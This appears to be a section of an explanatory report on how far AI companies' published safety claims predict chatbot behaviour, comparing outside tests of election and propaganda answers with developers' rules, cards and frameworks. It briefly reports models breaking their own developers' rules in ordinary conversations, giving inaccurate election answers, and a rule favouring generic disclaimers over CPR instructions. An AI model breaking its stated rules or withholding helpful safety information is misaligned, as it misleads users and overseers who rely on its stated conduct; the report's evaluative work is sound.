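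The evidence on political misinformation is also favourable. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, to test popular chatbots with false stories that foreign states had spread. The chatbots mostly rejected the stories. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, but still rejected them more often than not. The experiment supports the general claim that companies have made chatbots resistant to such stories, but not any particular figure in a company's own account.

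These successes are hard to compare with the failures, because journalists and researchers tend to choose products and harms that already worry them. A count of confirmed and refuted descriptions would mostly reflect those choices. The direct test would avoid this because researchers would choose products before anyone knew how they behaved.

### Whether critics test unusual conditions

Developers often object that critics don't test their products the way ordinary people use them. Meta did so in 2024, after Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reported that a majority of testers judged about half of the answers from several AI models inaccurate. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information* reports a Meta spokesperson's reply that Llama 2 "is a model for developers" and that Meta AI, the company's consumer product, had directed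 the testers to authoritative information.

The objection is sound if the company's claim was about the consumer product, since a test of the developer interface can't refute a statement about the website. It is much weaker if the company wrote that "our AI" gives reliable answers. Firms that build their own apps also normally use the developer interface. A voter who used an election app built on Llama 2 would have got whatever safeguards the app's developer had added, and perhaps none of Meta AI's.

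Critics can also exaggerate how common a failure is. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates from its own searches for bad behaviour, because its researchers were looking for interesting failures and often tailored scenarios to the models they were testing. One such failure is enough to disprove a developer's claim that it "never" happens, but disproving "rarely" requires a fair sample of ordinary requests.

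Strange test conditions can't fully explain the mismatches, because several of the tests used ordinary requests. The October election test used questions that people type into Google. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports a similar test in September, in which 29% of answers to generic questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or out of date. Without the incomplete answers, the figure is about 12%, close to the 13.9% in October, although the two groups used different questions and tested different sets of services. OpenAI's own test used simple, everyday conversations, and its best model still broke the rules in 11% of them.

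The objection is weak for safeguards against deliberate misuse, because attackers look for unusual conditions. A developer could avoid much of the argument by stating in advance which interface, language and conversation length a claim covers, so that critics would know which conditions a fair test must use.

### Which parts of a text carry information

Since nobody has run the direct test, any ranking of textual features is tentative. The number of safety terms in a card seems to be a poor guide to a particular product's safeguards, because it mostly reflects who wrote the card. A reader also can't infer much from a list of mechanisms, a ban in a usage policy or a word like "robust", since each can appear whether the protection is strong or weak.

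Lists of tests that a company might run are similarly weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 25% for proving that its safeguards would be sufficient. The framework lists ways to check a safeguard, such as measuring how often hired attackers get past it, but doesn't commit OpenAI to using any.

Statements about scope seem to be more useful. A careful reader of Anthropic's April text could have seen that the banner belonged to claude.ai and that up-to-date answers depended on web search, and so guessed where to look for failures. Dates and version numbers help for the same reason. Admissions of weakness also deserve more trust than boasts, because a company has little to gain by inventing a flaw. OpenAI, for example, warned users and testers of a problem in long conversations that a good score on short tests would have hidden.

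Rules that someone can check against a single answer are also informative. Rhodes and Singer had a panel of language models decide which obligations in various documents an AI assistant could keep or break in one response. The panel found that 68% of the obligations in the two companies' rulebooks met this test, compared with 32% in AI transparency laws and 25% in financial conduct rules. Laws and regulations mostly bind firms, so a reader can seldom use them to predict what a chatbot will say.

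Specific wording helps only if the rule expresses what the company wants. OpenAI's rule that refusals should usually be one sentence long was easy to test, and its own models followed it well. Its rule on imminent danger called for generic advice and a disclaimer, so AI judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although Ahmed and colleagues point out that CPR would prevent the harm. Rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 queries that force a model to choose between principles. They found thousands of cases in which the published rules contradicted each other or allowed more than one interpretation, so even a reader who knows all the rules can't tell what the model is supposed to do.

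A precise number is informative if it measures what the reader cares about. Anthropic reported exactly how often Claude searched the web and how many test questions it used, but a voter needed to know how often Claude's answers were right.
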